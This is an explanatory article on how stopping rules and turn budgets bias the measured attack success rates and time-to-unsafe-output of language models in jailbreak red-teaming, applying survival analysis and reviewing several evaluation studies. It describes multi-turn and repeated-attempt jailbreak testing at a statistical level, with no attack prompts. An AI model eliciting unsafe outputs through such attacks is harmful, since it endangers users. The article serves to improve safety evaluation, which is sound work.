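# Right-censoring bias in estimates of how often and how quickly language models produce unsafe outputs

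## Adversarial conversations, turn budgets and unobserved outcomes

Developers and outside researchers test the safety of a language model partly through red teaming, in which a tester, or more often a second language model, converses with the model and tries to get it to produce something it ought to refuse. Researchers call a successful attack a jailbreak. The conversation stops when an unsafe output appears, or when the testers run out of turns, time or money. If it stops without an unsafe output, nobody knows whether the model would have failed on the next turn, fifty turns later or not at all. Right-censoring bias is the error in an estimate of how often or how soon failures occur that results from treating these conversations as if the model would never have failed.

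Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, ran a small evaluation of this type. An attacker model talked to each of three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) about five forbidden objectives, with one conversation per pairing, so fifteen in all. A turn consisted of one message from the attacker and one reply. After each reply three judges, themselves language models, scored it from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the reply counted as a failure if at least two of them gave it 4 or more. The conversation ended at the first failure or at turn ten. (It would also have ended if the attacker had refused to attack twice running, but the reported average of 7.67 turns per conversation implies that this never happened.) The results fit in three lines:

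| Conversations | Last turn observed | Failure seen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | yes |
| 11 | 10 | no |

The turn of the first failure is known for four conversations and is known only to be greater than ten for the other eleven. The yes-or-no column is necessary because the middle column shows 10 both when a model fails at turn ten and when it gets through turn ten without failing.

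Medical statisticians have dealt with records like these for decades. Suppose a trial follows cancer patients for three years and closes with some of them still alive. If a patient died in month 14, the researchers know the survival time. If a patient is alive at the close, they know only that it exceeds 36 months. Statisticians call the second kind of record right-censored, because the true value lies to the right of the last observation on the time axis. *Bayes factors for two-group comparisons in Cox regression* lists two other causes of censoring, withdrawal and loss of contact, which leave researchers knowing only that the patient survived past the date of last contact. It would be wrong to treat censored patients as if they would never die, and *DeepSurv*, which describes a survival model for recommending treatments, says that discarding them can also bias the analysis. A trial stripped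 of its survivors makes any disease look deadlier. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, apply the same idea to language models, with the limit on how many responses an evaluator can generate in place of the trial's closing date.

The standard notation needs six quantities:

- The failure time, T, is the turn or attempt at which the first unsafe output occurs. It is infinite if none ever would.
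- The censoring time, C, is the turn or attempt at which observation would end if no failure had occurred. The record of a conversation holds the smaller of the two, min(T, C), and a flag for whether a failure was seen.
- The target horizon, H, is the conversation length for which someone wants the failure rate. It may well exceed C.
- The failure curve, F(t), is the probability that the first failure occurs by turn t.
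- The survival curve, S(t), is the probability of no failure by turn t, so S(t) = 1 − F(t).
- The hazard, h(t), is the probability of a first failure at turn t, given none before.

In continuous time the hazard is a rate, but turns are discrete, and there (as *Survival prediction models* explains) it is an ordinary conditional probability between zero and one. This makes the link between hazard and survival simple. To get past turn t, a conversation has to get past turn t − 1 and then not fail at turn t, which gives S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t)). Every conversation starts without a failure, so S(0) = 1, and applying the rule repeatedly gives

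S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

In Owiredu-Ashley's data, three of fifteen conversations failed at turn one, so the estimate of h(1) is 0.20. One of the remaining twelve failed at turn two, so h(2) is about 0.083. None of the other eleven failed at turns three to ten, so S(10) is 0.80 × 0.917, or 0.733, and F(10) is 0.267. There are no data for h(11).

The absence of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven conversations over eight turns give 88 chances to fail. If the true hazard were 2 per cent a turn, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing no failures, and a third of the surviving conversations would fail over the next twenty turns. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't claim to have found a stable property of any of the three models.

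T also depends on the attacker and the judge, as well as the model. The judge is whatever person, classifier or language model decides whether a response is unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge's verdict from the criterion it should apply, and describe the judge as an often highly imperfect stand-in for that criterion. If the judge misses an unsafe output, the conversation continues and its recorded time is too long.

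### Three questions behind one number

Most studies report a single figure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases in which the attacker obtained an unsafe output within the budget. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because it suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, while studies usually count the fraction of goals achieved, and a goal may get one try or several hundred. They criticize a published comparison in which one method got a single response per request and the other got the best of 392. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

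If the evaluator followed every conversation to a failure or to the full turn budget, the attack success rate (ASR) estimates how often the model fails within that budget. It does not estimate how often the model would fail over a longer conversation or how soon it fails, though readers tend to read it as measuring those too.

Two hypothetical models could both have an ASR of 30 per cent at ten turns but fail at different times. Model X fails only at turn one, while model Y has the same hazard at every turn, about 3.5 per cent. In a one-turn conversation, X fails 30 per cent of the time and Y 3.5 per cent. By turn thirty, X's ASR is still 30 per cent and Y's has reached 66 per cent. Y is therefore the better choice for single questions and X for a long-running assistant, even though their ten-turn ASRs are identical.

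Recording the turn of each failure would distinguish these two models, and the ability to use this timing is the main attraction of survival analysis for researchers who have applied it to language models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, argue for considering both whether a conversation fails and when. (They define failure as a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure, not as an unsafe output, but the timing is recorded in the same way.) Davidov and colleagues go further and predict when the first failure will occur. Neither approach recovers the turns that were never run. If testing stops at turn ten, Y's figure for turn thirty assumes that its hazard stays constant.

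Some evaluators avoid early stopping. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and had a judge label each finished dialogue as safe or unsafe. This design estimates the failure rate within each of the four turn budgets, but it requires a new set of dialogues for each length, and outcomes beyond seven turns are still unobserved.

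### What a budget counts

A budget is the maximum number of turns, attempts or model calls that the evaluator allows, so a budget of ten can mean different things in different studies.

Owiredu-Ashley's ten turns belong to the same conversation. The model's input at each turn includes everything before it, so its hazard at turn six depends on how turns one to five went. The hazard can rise as context accumulates, which is the premise of multi-turn attacks, but it can also fall. In Owiredu-Ashley's conversations without a failure, the scores varied at first and then settled near refusal by turns six to ten.

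Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, also allowed ten, but these were fresh attempts. Topol opened a new conversation each time and sent exactly the same prompt, until the first failure or the tenth try. The model carries nothing over from one attempt to the next, and the outcome varies only because models generate text with some randomness. If each attempt fails with the same probability p, the hazard is p throughout and F(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^t. (Pool many prompts and the overall hazard will fall anyway, because the prompts with a high p drop out early. A falling curve for the pool is therefore no proof that the model hardens.)

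A budget can also count attack strategies, which are plans for a whole conversation, if the attacker may start over with a new one. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that multi-turn studies mix all these kinds of budget, and they set separate limits on turns, retries, interactions with the target model and sampled strategies. They concluded that for some methods ASR partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

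Results in one unit cannot be converted into another using only the number of attempts or turns, because the chances to fail can be related in different ways. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a given request. Ten independent attempts produce at least one failure about 40 per cent of the time. Ten turns in one conversation produce a failure only 5 per cent of the time if the model keeps refusing after its first refusal, but could do so far more than 40 per cent of the time if each reply makes the model more likely to fail on the next turn.

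*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that an attacker who gets credit for a success at any of N turns has had N chances, so the fair comparison is with a single-turn attacker who gets N attempts. This seems right as a rule for ranking attackers, but it equalises only the number of chances, not the probability of success at each, so it gives no way to compute one rate from the other. The paper's own remedy is to score only the last turn, which changes the event being measured. A conversation that fails at turn three and ends in a refusal then counts as no failure, and the score no longer measures T.

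He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, instead propose measuring budgets in target calls, where one call is one response generated by the model under attack. Anyone can count these, even for a commercial model whose compute use is secret, and every method has to use them. But in their protocol the model receives only the current prompt at each call, so twenty calls are not a twenty-turn conversation. A larger budget also doesn't help every method. One that works through a fixed list of eight prompts has none left after the eighth call, so its ASR stays flat from then on.

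### Why conversations stop

What an analyst can infer from a stopped conversation depends on what stopped it. There are five main reasons.

- A failure occurred. The record then gives T exactly, and this is not censoring.
- The budget ran out. The developers of *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) allowed ten turns and treated dialogues still safe at that point as right-censored; Li and colleagues did the same at eight. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) the limit is five turns, and only requests that the model had already withstood in a single-turn test get a conversation at all.
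- The evaluator cut costs. In *EvoFlint* (2026), an automated search for weaknesses, a run ends after three consecutive refusals, on the reasoning that a strategy going nowhere uses up budget that more promising ones could have.
- The attacker gave up. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker model declined to write an attack on three occasions, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The turn counter advanced although no message reached the model. In earlier trial runs of thirty turns the attacker also drifted: somewhere past turn fifteen it dropped its objective and made polite conversation, which is why Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten.
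- A technical limit intervened. He and colleagues mention providers' rate limits and the suspension of accounts that send repeated adversarial queries. Caps on output length have a similar effect, and in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, answers cut off by a token cap (tokens are the word fragments in which models write) stay in the data as right-censored records.

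Recorded times can mislead when the attacker drifts away from the attack. If the attacker stops attacking at turn fifteen and the conversation reaches turn thirty without an unsafe output, the recorded time is thirty turns, but the last fifteen provide no evidence of how well the model resists attack.

The usual corrections for censoring, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assume that subjects who drop out have the same prospects as those who stay, a condition that the medical tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* calls uninformative censoring. A ten-turn limit fixed in advance meets this condition because it applies equally to every conversation. A rule that stops a conversation after three refusals probably violates it, because a model that has just refused three times in a row is less likely to fail next. The rule therefore removes the safest conversations, and an analyst who treats the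 remaining ones as typical will overstate the failure rate. Counting the stopped conversations as safe produces the opposite error. An attacker that gives up could cause the same bias as the stopping rule. Owiredu-Ashley suggests, but has not established, that Gemini's refusals may have triggered the attacker's own refusals.

Stopping is called informative when it depends on how likely the conversation was to fail next. Topol uses the word differently when it describes the censoring in the ten-attempt test as "informative", meaning only that surviving ten attempts is evidence of robustness. That censoring is not informative in the statistical sense, because the limit was ten for every prompt.

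Davidov and colleagues allow an evaluator to give different prompts different budgets, provided that the choice depends on the prompt and is made before sampling begins. Adjusting the budget in response to the model's outputs makes C and T dependent, and their guarantees no longer hold. An outsider can check whether an evaluation followed this rule only if the log records why each conversation stopped, along with the time and the flag.

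## How counting stopped conversations as safe lowers the measured failure rate

Many evaluators summarize a log of this kind as the percentage of conversations with a failure. If a conversation stopped before the target horizon H with no unsafe output, this calculation assumes it would have stayed safe through turn H. The resulting percentage, called the stopped-as-safe rate, is too low on average.

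The evaluator sees a failure only if it happens no later than the censoring time, which means T ≤ C. To count towards the rate at horizon H, it must also happen no later than turn H. Both conditions hold exactly when T ≤ min(C, H), so the stopped-as-safe rate estimates P(T ≤ min(C, H)). The evaluator wants F(H), which is P(T ≤ H). Any conversation that would fail by turn H either fails while the evaluator is still running it or would have failed after the evaluator stopped. The probabilities of these two outcomes add up to F(H), and rearranging gives

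P(T ≤ min(C, H)) = F(H) − P(C < T ≤ H).

The left side is the failure rate the evaluator sees. F(H) is the rate the evaluator would see if every conversation ran until it failed or reached turn H. The subtracted term is the probability that a conversation stops early but would have failed by turn H if it had continued. Since a probability cannot be negative, the rate measured by counting stopped conversations as safe cannot exceed the true rate on average, provided the judge labels every response correctly.

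The derivation holds regardless of why conversations stop. If an evaluator mainly abandons the conversations least likely to fail (a case of informative stopping), the subtracted term shrinks but never becomes negative.

### One hundred conversations

Suppose a model has a hazard of 10 per cent at every turn, and an evaluator wants to estimate its failure rate over ten turns. The evaluator plans 100 conversations and, to save money, picks 40 at random to stop after turn 5. The other 60 can run to turn 10. A conversation ends as soon as a failure occurs.

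The chance of completing ten turns without an unsafe output is 0.9^10, or 34.9 per cent, so the true failure rate is 65.1 per cent. The table gives expected numbers, which is why they include fractions of a conversation.

| Planned last turn | Conversations | Would fail in turns 1–5 | Would fail in turns 6–10 | Would not fail by turn 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40 | 16.4 | 9.7 (not run) | 13.9 (not run) |
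| 10 | 60 | 24.6 | 14.5 | 20.9 |

The evaluator sees 16.4 + 24.6 + 14.5 = 55.5 failures. Counting every other conversation as safe gives a failure rate of 55.5 per cent, which is 9.7 points too low because it leaves out the 9.7 failures that would have occurred after turn 5 in the 40 short conversations. The formula gives the same gap. A conversation has a 40 per cent chance of being short, a 59.0 per cent chance of getting through five turns without a failure, and then a 41.0 per cent chance of failing in the next five. Multiplying these gives 0.40 × 0.590 × 0.410 = 0.097.

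Running more conversations does not remove the bias. With 100 conversations, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so a test will occasionally give 65 per cent by chance. With 10,000, the standard deviation falls to about half a point, and the estimate stays close to 55.5 per cent.

An analyst who sees this problem might drop the 23.6 conversations whose outcome at turn 10 is unknown, all of which stopped after turn 5. That leaves 76.4 conversations, of which 55.5 failed. The resulting failure rate of 72.6 per cent is 7.5 points too high.

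Dropping stopped conversations biases the estimate because it keeps short conversations only if they fail. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes the same mistake in cancer research, where patients followed for less than five years count only if they die. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) points out that this over-represents short survival times.

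The dropped conversations had already got through five turns without failing, so their chance of failing by turn 10 was 41.0 per cent, against 65.1 per cent for a conversation that had yet to start. Removing this lower-risk group raises the measured failure rate. If the analyst instead dropped all 40 short conversations, including the ones that failed, the rate would be 39.1 failures out of 60, or 65.1 per cent. This estimate is correct because the evaluator chose the 40 at random, but it discards much of the data, and survival methods reach the same answer using all 100 conversations. Without random choice, dropping conversations can make the rate too high or too low. It would be too low if the evaluator had tended to stop conversations that were about to fail.

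The size of both errors depends on the hazard. Here is the same design, with 40 conversations stopping after turn 5, for three different models:

| Hazard per turn | True rate by turn 10 | Stopped conversations counted as safe | Stopped conversations dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 55.5% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

At a hazard of 50 per cent, almost every conversation fails before turn 5, so stopping there misses very few failures. At 1 per cent, the stopped-as-safe rate is 1.9 percentage points too low, which is about a fifth of the true rate. The evaluator left out 200 of the 1,000 turns needed to take every conversation to turn 10. When failures are rare, each turn adds about the same number of them, so leaving out a fifth of the turns misses about a fifth of the failures. Evaluators of well-defended models usually see low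 hazards like this.

*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) measured the size of this bias in drug trials. It studied the incidence proportion, which is the number of patients with a given side effect divided by the number of patients in the group. This is the medical equivalent of the stopped-as-safe rate, because it counts a patient who left after a month as if doctors had watched that patient for the whole trial. Across 17 trials and 186 types of side effect, its average bias was less than 5 per cent relative to an estimator that handles censoring properly, compared with 15 per cent in the 100-conversation example. The size of the bias depended mainly on how much censoring there was and on how many patients had an event, such as death, that ruled out a later side effect. The average covers only periods within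 the trials' own follow-up, so it does not account for side effects that would have appeared after the trials closed.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge that sometimes labels safe responses as unsafe can push the stopped-as-safe rate above the true rate. For a single attempt with true success probability α, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate (ASR) as α times the judge's true-positive rate plus (1 − α) times its false-positive rate. A model that never produces an unsafe output would therefore have an expected ASR equal to the false-positive rate.

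False alarms are more likely in longer conversations, because every extra response is another chance for one. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model has a 9.6 per cent chance of a recorded failure within ten turns and about a 60 per cent chance within ninety. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic for attempts with a real 1 per cent chance of success, and warn that picking the best of many responses can also amplify false positives. In one experiment, they sent each of 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 100 times. A judge that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases counted a success on every request, while one that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted a success on half of them. The responses included incoherent and unrelated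 text, but Nguyen and colleagues say that the disagreement alone doesn't prove which judge was wrong.

Judge errors can also hide the censoring bias. In the 100-conversation example, a judge that wrongly flagged about 3.3 per cent of safe responses would raise the stopped-as-safe rate from 55.5 to 65.1 per cent. This matches the true rate only because the two errors cancel, so fixing only the judge would make the estimate worse.

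### Equal budgets and the attack success rate

The ordinary ASR is still an unbiased estimate of F(B), the failure rate at turn B, if every conversation has the same budget of B turns and the judge is correct. No conversation can then stop before turn B without a failure, so P(C < T ≤ H) is zero when H = B. The estimate applies to the attacker and the kinds of request that the evaluator used.

The protocol of He and colleagues meets this condition. They stop at the first success and otherwise use all B target calls, and they include the budget in the name of the result, ASR@B. Nguyen and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, which permits early stopping by allowing each request i its own number of attempts K_i, up to a maximum K. Stopping after a success doesn't change the result. But if an evaluator also stops early on requests that look hopeless, the same formula produces a stopped-as-safe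 rate, and a reader can't tell from the formula whether this happened.

An error enters when someone uses F(B) as the answer to a different question. Take a model with a hazard of 5 per cent at every turn, and three evaluators who test it with different budgets:

- With five turns, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent.
- With ten turns, it is 40 per cent.
- With thirty turns, it is 79 per cent.

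All three evaluators report the correct failure rate for the turn budget they used. But a company that reads the 23 per cent as the failure rate for thirty-turn conversations underestimates that rate by 56 percentage points. This is the same bias as before, with C = 5 for every conversation and H = 30. It is larger than in the 100-conversation example because the evaluator stopped every surviving conversation early, and much further from the horizon.

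People also read the ASR as a measure of how safe the model is in general. That reading sets no limit on the number of turns, so H is effectively infinite. At a constant hazard of 5 per cent, every conversation eventually fails, so F(∞) is 100 per cent. The same is true at a constant hazard of 0.01 per cent. F(∞) is therefore a poor way to compare models, and a failure rate means little without a stated number of turns.

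Davidov and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which each response to a prompt has a one in a million chance of being unsafe and the evaluator can sample only ten responses per prompt. If all 10,000 prompts in a test were like this, the evaluator would have about a nine in ten chance of recording no failures. An ASR of zero would be a good estimate for ten responses, since the true F(10) is 0.001 per cent, but the chance of at least one unsafe output over a million responses to the same prompt is 63 per cent.

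The obvious remedy is to state the budget and its unit next to the percentage, as in "23 per cent within five turns". Studies often leave this out. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the calculation.

### Conversations that would never have failed

A developer could defend the stopped-as-safe rate by arguing that the stopped conversations really were safe, since there is no reason to assume that a model that refused for ten turns would give in later. This argument has some merit, because some conversations may have an infinite failure time, for example because the model keeps repeating its earlier refusal. If every stopped conversation were like that, the subtracted term would be zero and the stopped-as-safe rate would be correct.

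An evaluator can't identify these conversations from records that end at turn C. Suppose two models both have a hazard of 5 per cent per turn for the first ten turns. After that, one never fails and the other continues to fail at 5 per cent a turn. By turn thirty, their failure rates are 40 and 79 per cent. An evaluator who stops at turn ten can't tell the models apart, because any set of ten-turn records is equally probable under both. Testing more conversations would not help unless some of them ran past the tenth turn.

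Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use an infinite T only when the event, an AI agent completing its task, never occurs. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how many attack strategies it takes to make an AI agent assist with something illicit, instead uses infinity when no attack succeeds within the maximum number of strategies allowed. This doesn't affect estimates of the hazard for strategies within that maximum, because an agent that has resisted them all contributes the same information either way. But readers could be misled if they took infinity to mean that the agent was immune.

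Without assumptions about the unseen turns, an evaluator can calculate only a range for the failure rate by turn 10. In the 100-conversation example, the evaluator saw 55.5 failures and doesn't know what would have happened in 23.6 conversations. The rate is 55.5 per cent if none of those would have failed by turn 10, and 79.1 per cent if all of them would have. Counting stopped conversations as safe gives the lowest, most favourable value in this range. Leaving sampling error aside, an evaluator could correctly report it as "at least 55.5 per cent", but it is a mistake to report it as the estimate.

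A developer can justifiably count a stopped conversation as safe when whatever stopped it would also have stopped it in real use. Statisticians call an event that rules out the event of interest a competing event. A patient who dies before having a side effect can never have one, so Stegherr and colleagues consider it correct for the incidence proportion to count that patient as having had none. They consider it incorrect to do the same for a patient whose observation simply ended. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* makes a similar distinction for reasoning tasks by using separate codes for answers that are correct, incorrect or cut off by the token cap. A finished wrong answer rules out a right one from that attempt, while a truncated answer might have turned out either right or wrong.

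Suppose a chatbot product permanently closes a conversation after three refusals. If the test applies the same rule, a conversation closed this way cannot fail later, so the evaluator should count it as safe over any horizon. If the evaluator stopped the conversation only to save money, it could have continued for a user, so its record is right-censored.

An evaluator has to decide what the failure rate is meant to measure before deciding how to count conversations in which the attacker gave up. If it measures how often this particular attacker succeeds, giving up is part of the attacker's behaviour, and the conversation counts as complete. If it measures how long the model holds out under continued pressure, the conversation is censored, because the pressure stopped before the outcome was known.

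### Comparing models tested with different budgets

Counting stopped conversations as safe would not change how models rank if it biased every model's failure rate equally, but the bias differs when models are tested for different numbers of turns. If one laboratory tests Model V for ten turns and another tests Model W for five, using the same attacker and judge, Model W could appear safer only because it had fewer turns in which to fail.

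| Model | Hazard per turn | Budget used | Reported ASR | True rate by turn 5 | True rate by turn 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 5% | 10 turns | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| W | 8% | 5 turns | 34% | 34% | 57% |

W is more likely to fail at each turn, so it has the higher failure rate when conversations of the same length are compared. Its reported failure rate is lower because its test ended sooner.

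If Model V's laboratory recorded the turn of each failure, the analyst can fix the comparison without new testing by setting H to 5, the longest horizon that both tests covered, and ignoring V's later failures. The subtracted term is then zero for both models, and the comparison is 23 against 34 per cent. This discards V's data on turns 6 to 10, but it requires no assumptions about turns that nobody ran. If the laboratory recorded only whether each conversation failed, the analyst can't calculate V's failure rate through turn 5. More generally, Chouldechova and colleagues note that analysts often can't fix incompatible ASRs afterwards unless the evaluators logged the experiment in great detail.

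Unequal stopping can also reverse a ranking when the stated budgets match. Suppose both laboratories allow up to ten turns, but a rate limit cuts off a random half of W's conversations after turn 2. W's expected stopped-as-safe rate is then 36 per cent, still below V's 40. Both reports would give a budget of ten turns, and readers could not detect the difference unless the reports also listed when and why conversations stopped. A significance test would not expose the problem either, because it checks whether a gap could be due to chance, and with enough conversations this gap would be highly significant.

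Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a comparison in which one method had 392 attempts and an ASR of 89 per cent, while the other had one attempt and an ASR of 31 per cent. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98 per cent of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that the first method is better.

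Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a published test of 17 jailbreak methods. Each method got about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline, the unaltered request, got only one. They gave the baseline 50 attempts on Llama 2 and made the model's output more random. Its attack success rate was 83 per cent, compared with the 31 per cent published for a single attempt. The best of the 17 methods scored 88 per cent, and most scored below 60. The comparison isn't exact, since the judges differed and the added randomness probably helped, but it suggests that much of the methods' apparent advantage came from having more attempts.

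Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two methods reverse when they changed how many responses each could generate per request. On the model Vicuna, a method allowed up to 25 responses had a lead of 32 percentage points over a method allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the first method lost by 50 points. They caution that the new set-up also reduced the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so they can't tell how much of the reversal was due to the number of responses. They recommend matching response budgets in any comparison and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

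Attacks need to be compared at the same budget because there is no standard adjustment for unequal budgets. When Zhang and colleagues cut the resources available to several multi-turn attacks, those that rely on restarting or backtracking lost much of their success rate, while others lost little. A correction factor derived from one attack would therefore be wrong for another. A matched comparison is also valid only for the budget used, because the ranking of attacks can change as the shared budget grows, as He and colleagues found.

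## How stopping distorts estimates of the time to an unsafe output

Evaluators who record the turn on which each failure occurs often report an average failure time alongside the attack success rate (ASR), and censoring distorts this average as well.

Take a model with a hazard of 5 per cent at every turn. Its mean failure time is 1/0.05, or 20 turns. An evaluator runs 100 conversations and stops each one at the first failure or at turn ten. The expected result is 40.1 failures and 59.9 conversations that reach turn ten without one. An analyst who wants a single failure time from these records might try either of two calculations:

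- Entering 10 for every conversation that did not fail gives an average of 8.0 turns.
- Leaving those conversations out and averaging only the failures gives 5.1 turns.

The 8.0 is the expected value of min(T, 10), which equals (1 − 0.95^10)/0.05. Conversations without a failure contribute 0.599 × 10, or 5.99, of that total. Failures contribute the remaining 2.04, and dividing that by their share of conversations, 0.401, gives their mean of 5.1.

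Both averages are far below 20 because no recorded time can exceed ten. The failures-only average is lower still because it leaves out the conversations that lasted longest. An evaluator who reports that 40 per cent of conversations failed, at turn 5.1 on average, makes failure look rarer and faster than it is. Readers will conclude that conversations either fail early or never fail, when every conversation would eventually fail and the typical one would take much longer than five turns.

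The failures-only average is also nearly useless for comparing well-defended models. Here are three models, each tested for ten turns:

| Hazard per turn | True mean failure time | Average with 10 entered for non-failures | Average of failures only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 turns | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 20 turns | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 100 turns | 9.6 | 5.4 |

From the middle row to the bottom one, the true mean rises fivefold, but the failures-only average rises by only 0.3 turns. When the hazard is very low, the few failures are spread almost evenly over the ten turns, so their average is close to 5.5 whatever the exact hazard is, and it depends mostly on the turn budget. If the evaluator tested the 5 per cent model for thirty turns instead of ten, its failures-only average would rise from 5.1 to 11.8.

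If the hazard is constant, the records are enough to recover the true mean. The 100 conversations ran for about 803 turns in total and produced about 40 failures, or one failure every 20 turns.

### Medians and restricted means

The median is often a better choice than the mean. It is the first turn t by which at least half of all conversations have failed (S(t) ≤ 0.5). An analyst doesn't need to know when the slower conversations fail, only that they lasted longer. When every conversation has the same budget, an analyst can estimate the median if and only if at least half of them fail within that budget.

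In the example, the survival curve is still at 0.60 when testing stops, so the evaluator can report only that the median is later than turn 10. The true median is turn 14. The median of the failures alone is turn 5, which is too low for the same reason as the failures-only average.

The mean is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on the longest failure times, which the budget cuts off. If even one conversation in a thousand would never fail, the mean is infinite.

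Statisticians get around this with the restricted mean, which is the average of min(T, H) for a stated horizon H. It equals

S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H − 1),

because each term is the share of conversations still running at the start of a turn, and adding up those shares counts the turns. In the example, the restricted mean over ten turns is 8.0. So the analyst who entered 10 for every non-failure calculated a valid quantity and gave it the wrong name. "Conversations last 8.0 of the first ten turns on average" is correct, while "the model fails after 8.0 turns on average" is not. If conversations have different budgets, averaging the recorded times no longer gives the restricted mean, and the analyst has to estimate the survival curve first (usually with the Kaplan–Meier estimator).

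A restricted mean has to be reported with its horizon, since changing the horizon can reverse a comparison. The hypothetical Models X and Y have the same ten-turn ASR of 30 per cent, but their restricted means over that horizon are 7.3 and 8.6 turns. X looks worse because all its failures happen at turn one. Over thirty turns, X looks better, with a restricted mean of 21.3 turns compared with 18.8 for Y, because Y's conversations keep failing after turn ten.

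Owiredu-Ashley published both kinds of average for the same fifteen conversations. The "average jailbreak round" of 1.25, which the abstract features, is a failures-only mean from four conversations. The "average rounds completed" of 7.67 is the restricted mean over ten turns, although the paper doesn't call it that. By model, the restricted means are 6.4 turns for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.4 for GPT-5.2. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each failed once in five conversations, and their means differ only because Gemini failed at turn one and GPT-5.2 at turn two.

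(Gemini's figure includes the three turns lost to attacker refusals. Owiredu-Ashley counts these as three of ten possible attack turns, but an average of 8.2 over five conversations makes 41 turns, so Gemini faced 38 attacks.)

Li and colleagues measured how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure and sorted the conversations by predicted risk. They reported a median of "7.8+" to "8.0+" turns for the low-risk group, depending on the statistical model. The plus signs mean that the true median could be much higher, because testing ended at turn eight and the study could not measure a longer one. The gap between this group and the high-risk group, whose medians were 4.1 to 4.6 turns, could therefore be much larger than it looks.

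### Three small models and sixty repeated prompts

Topol's test is small, but it applies survival analysis directly to unsafe outputs. It sent each prompt up to ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The 60 prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. The test covered three small models that can run on a laptop: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Qwen3 (4 billion). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the responses. It counted a response as a failure if the tested model complied outright, or if it refused the overall goal but still gave specific, usable steps towards it.

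| Model | Failed within 10 attempts | No failure by attempt 5 | No failure by attempt 10 | Published median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 10% | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 52% | 57% | 48% | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 97% | 93% | 6 |

The published medians can't be medians of the failure time. Llama's survival curve never falls below 0.90, so its median, if it exists, is beyond attempt ten. Phi-3 Mini's curve crosses 0.5 between attempts six and ten, not at attempt two.

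Topol states that the medians come from the survival curves, and according to a note to the results, a dash replaces the median where more than half of the prompts were censored. But the only dash is for Qwen on general harm, where no prompt failed. Most likely, the medians cover only the prompts that failed, though this is inferred from the numbers and Topol does not state it. On illegal activities, for example, one of Llama's 20 prompts failed, and the published median is 3, which is presumably the attempt at which that prompt failed.

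The error matters for anyone using the medians to choose a model, because they make Llama and Phi-3 Mini appear to fail equally fast, even though Phi-3 Mini failed on five times as many prompts. Of the twelve possible medians (one overall and one in each of three categories, for each of three models), only three can be estimated from ten attempts, all for Phi-3 Mini.

The log-rank tests don't have this problem. A log-rank test compares two survival curves. At each attempt, it takes the prompts that have not yet failed and calculates how many failures each model would be expected to have if both had the same hazard. It then adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers. A prompt that reaches attempt ten without a failure counts at every attempt and is never assigned a failure time.

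Phi-3 Mini differed significantly from both Llama and Qwen (p < 0.0001 for each), while Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.48). Phi-3 Mini differed most from the other two on misinformation, where it failed on 80 per cent of prompts. No pair differed significantly on illegal activities. On general harm, Llama had four failures and Qwen had none (p = 0.037). This difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the nine category tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.006, although Topol treats it as real.

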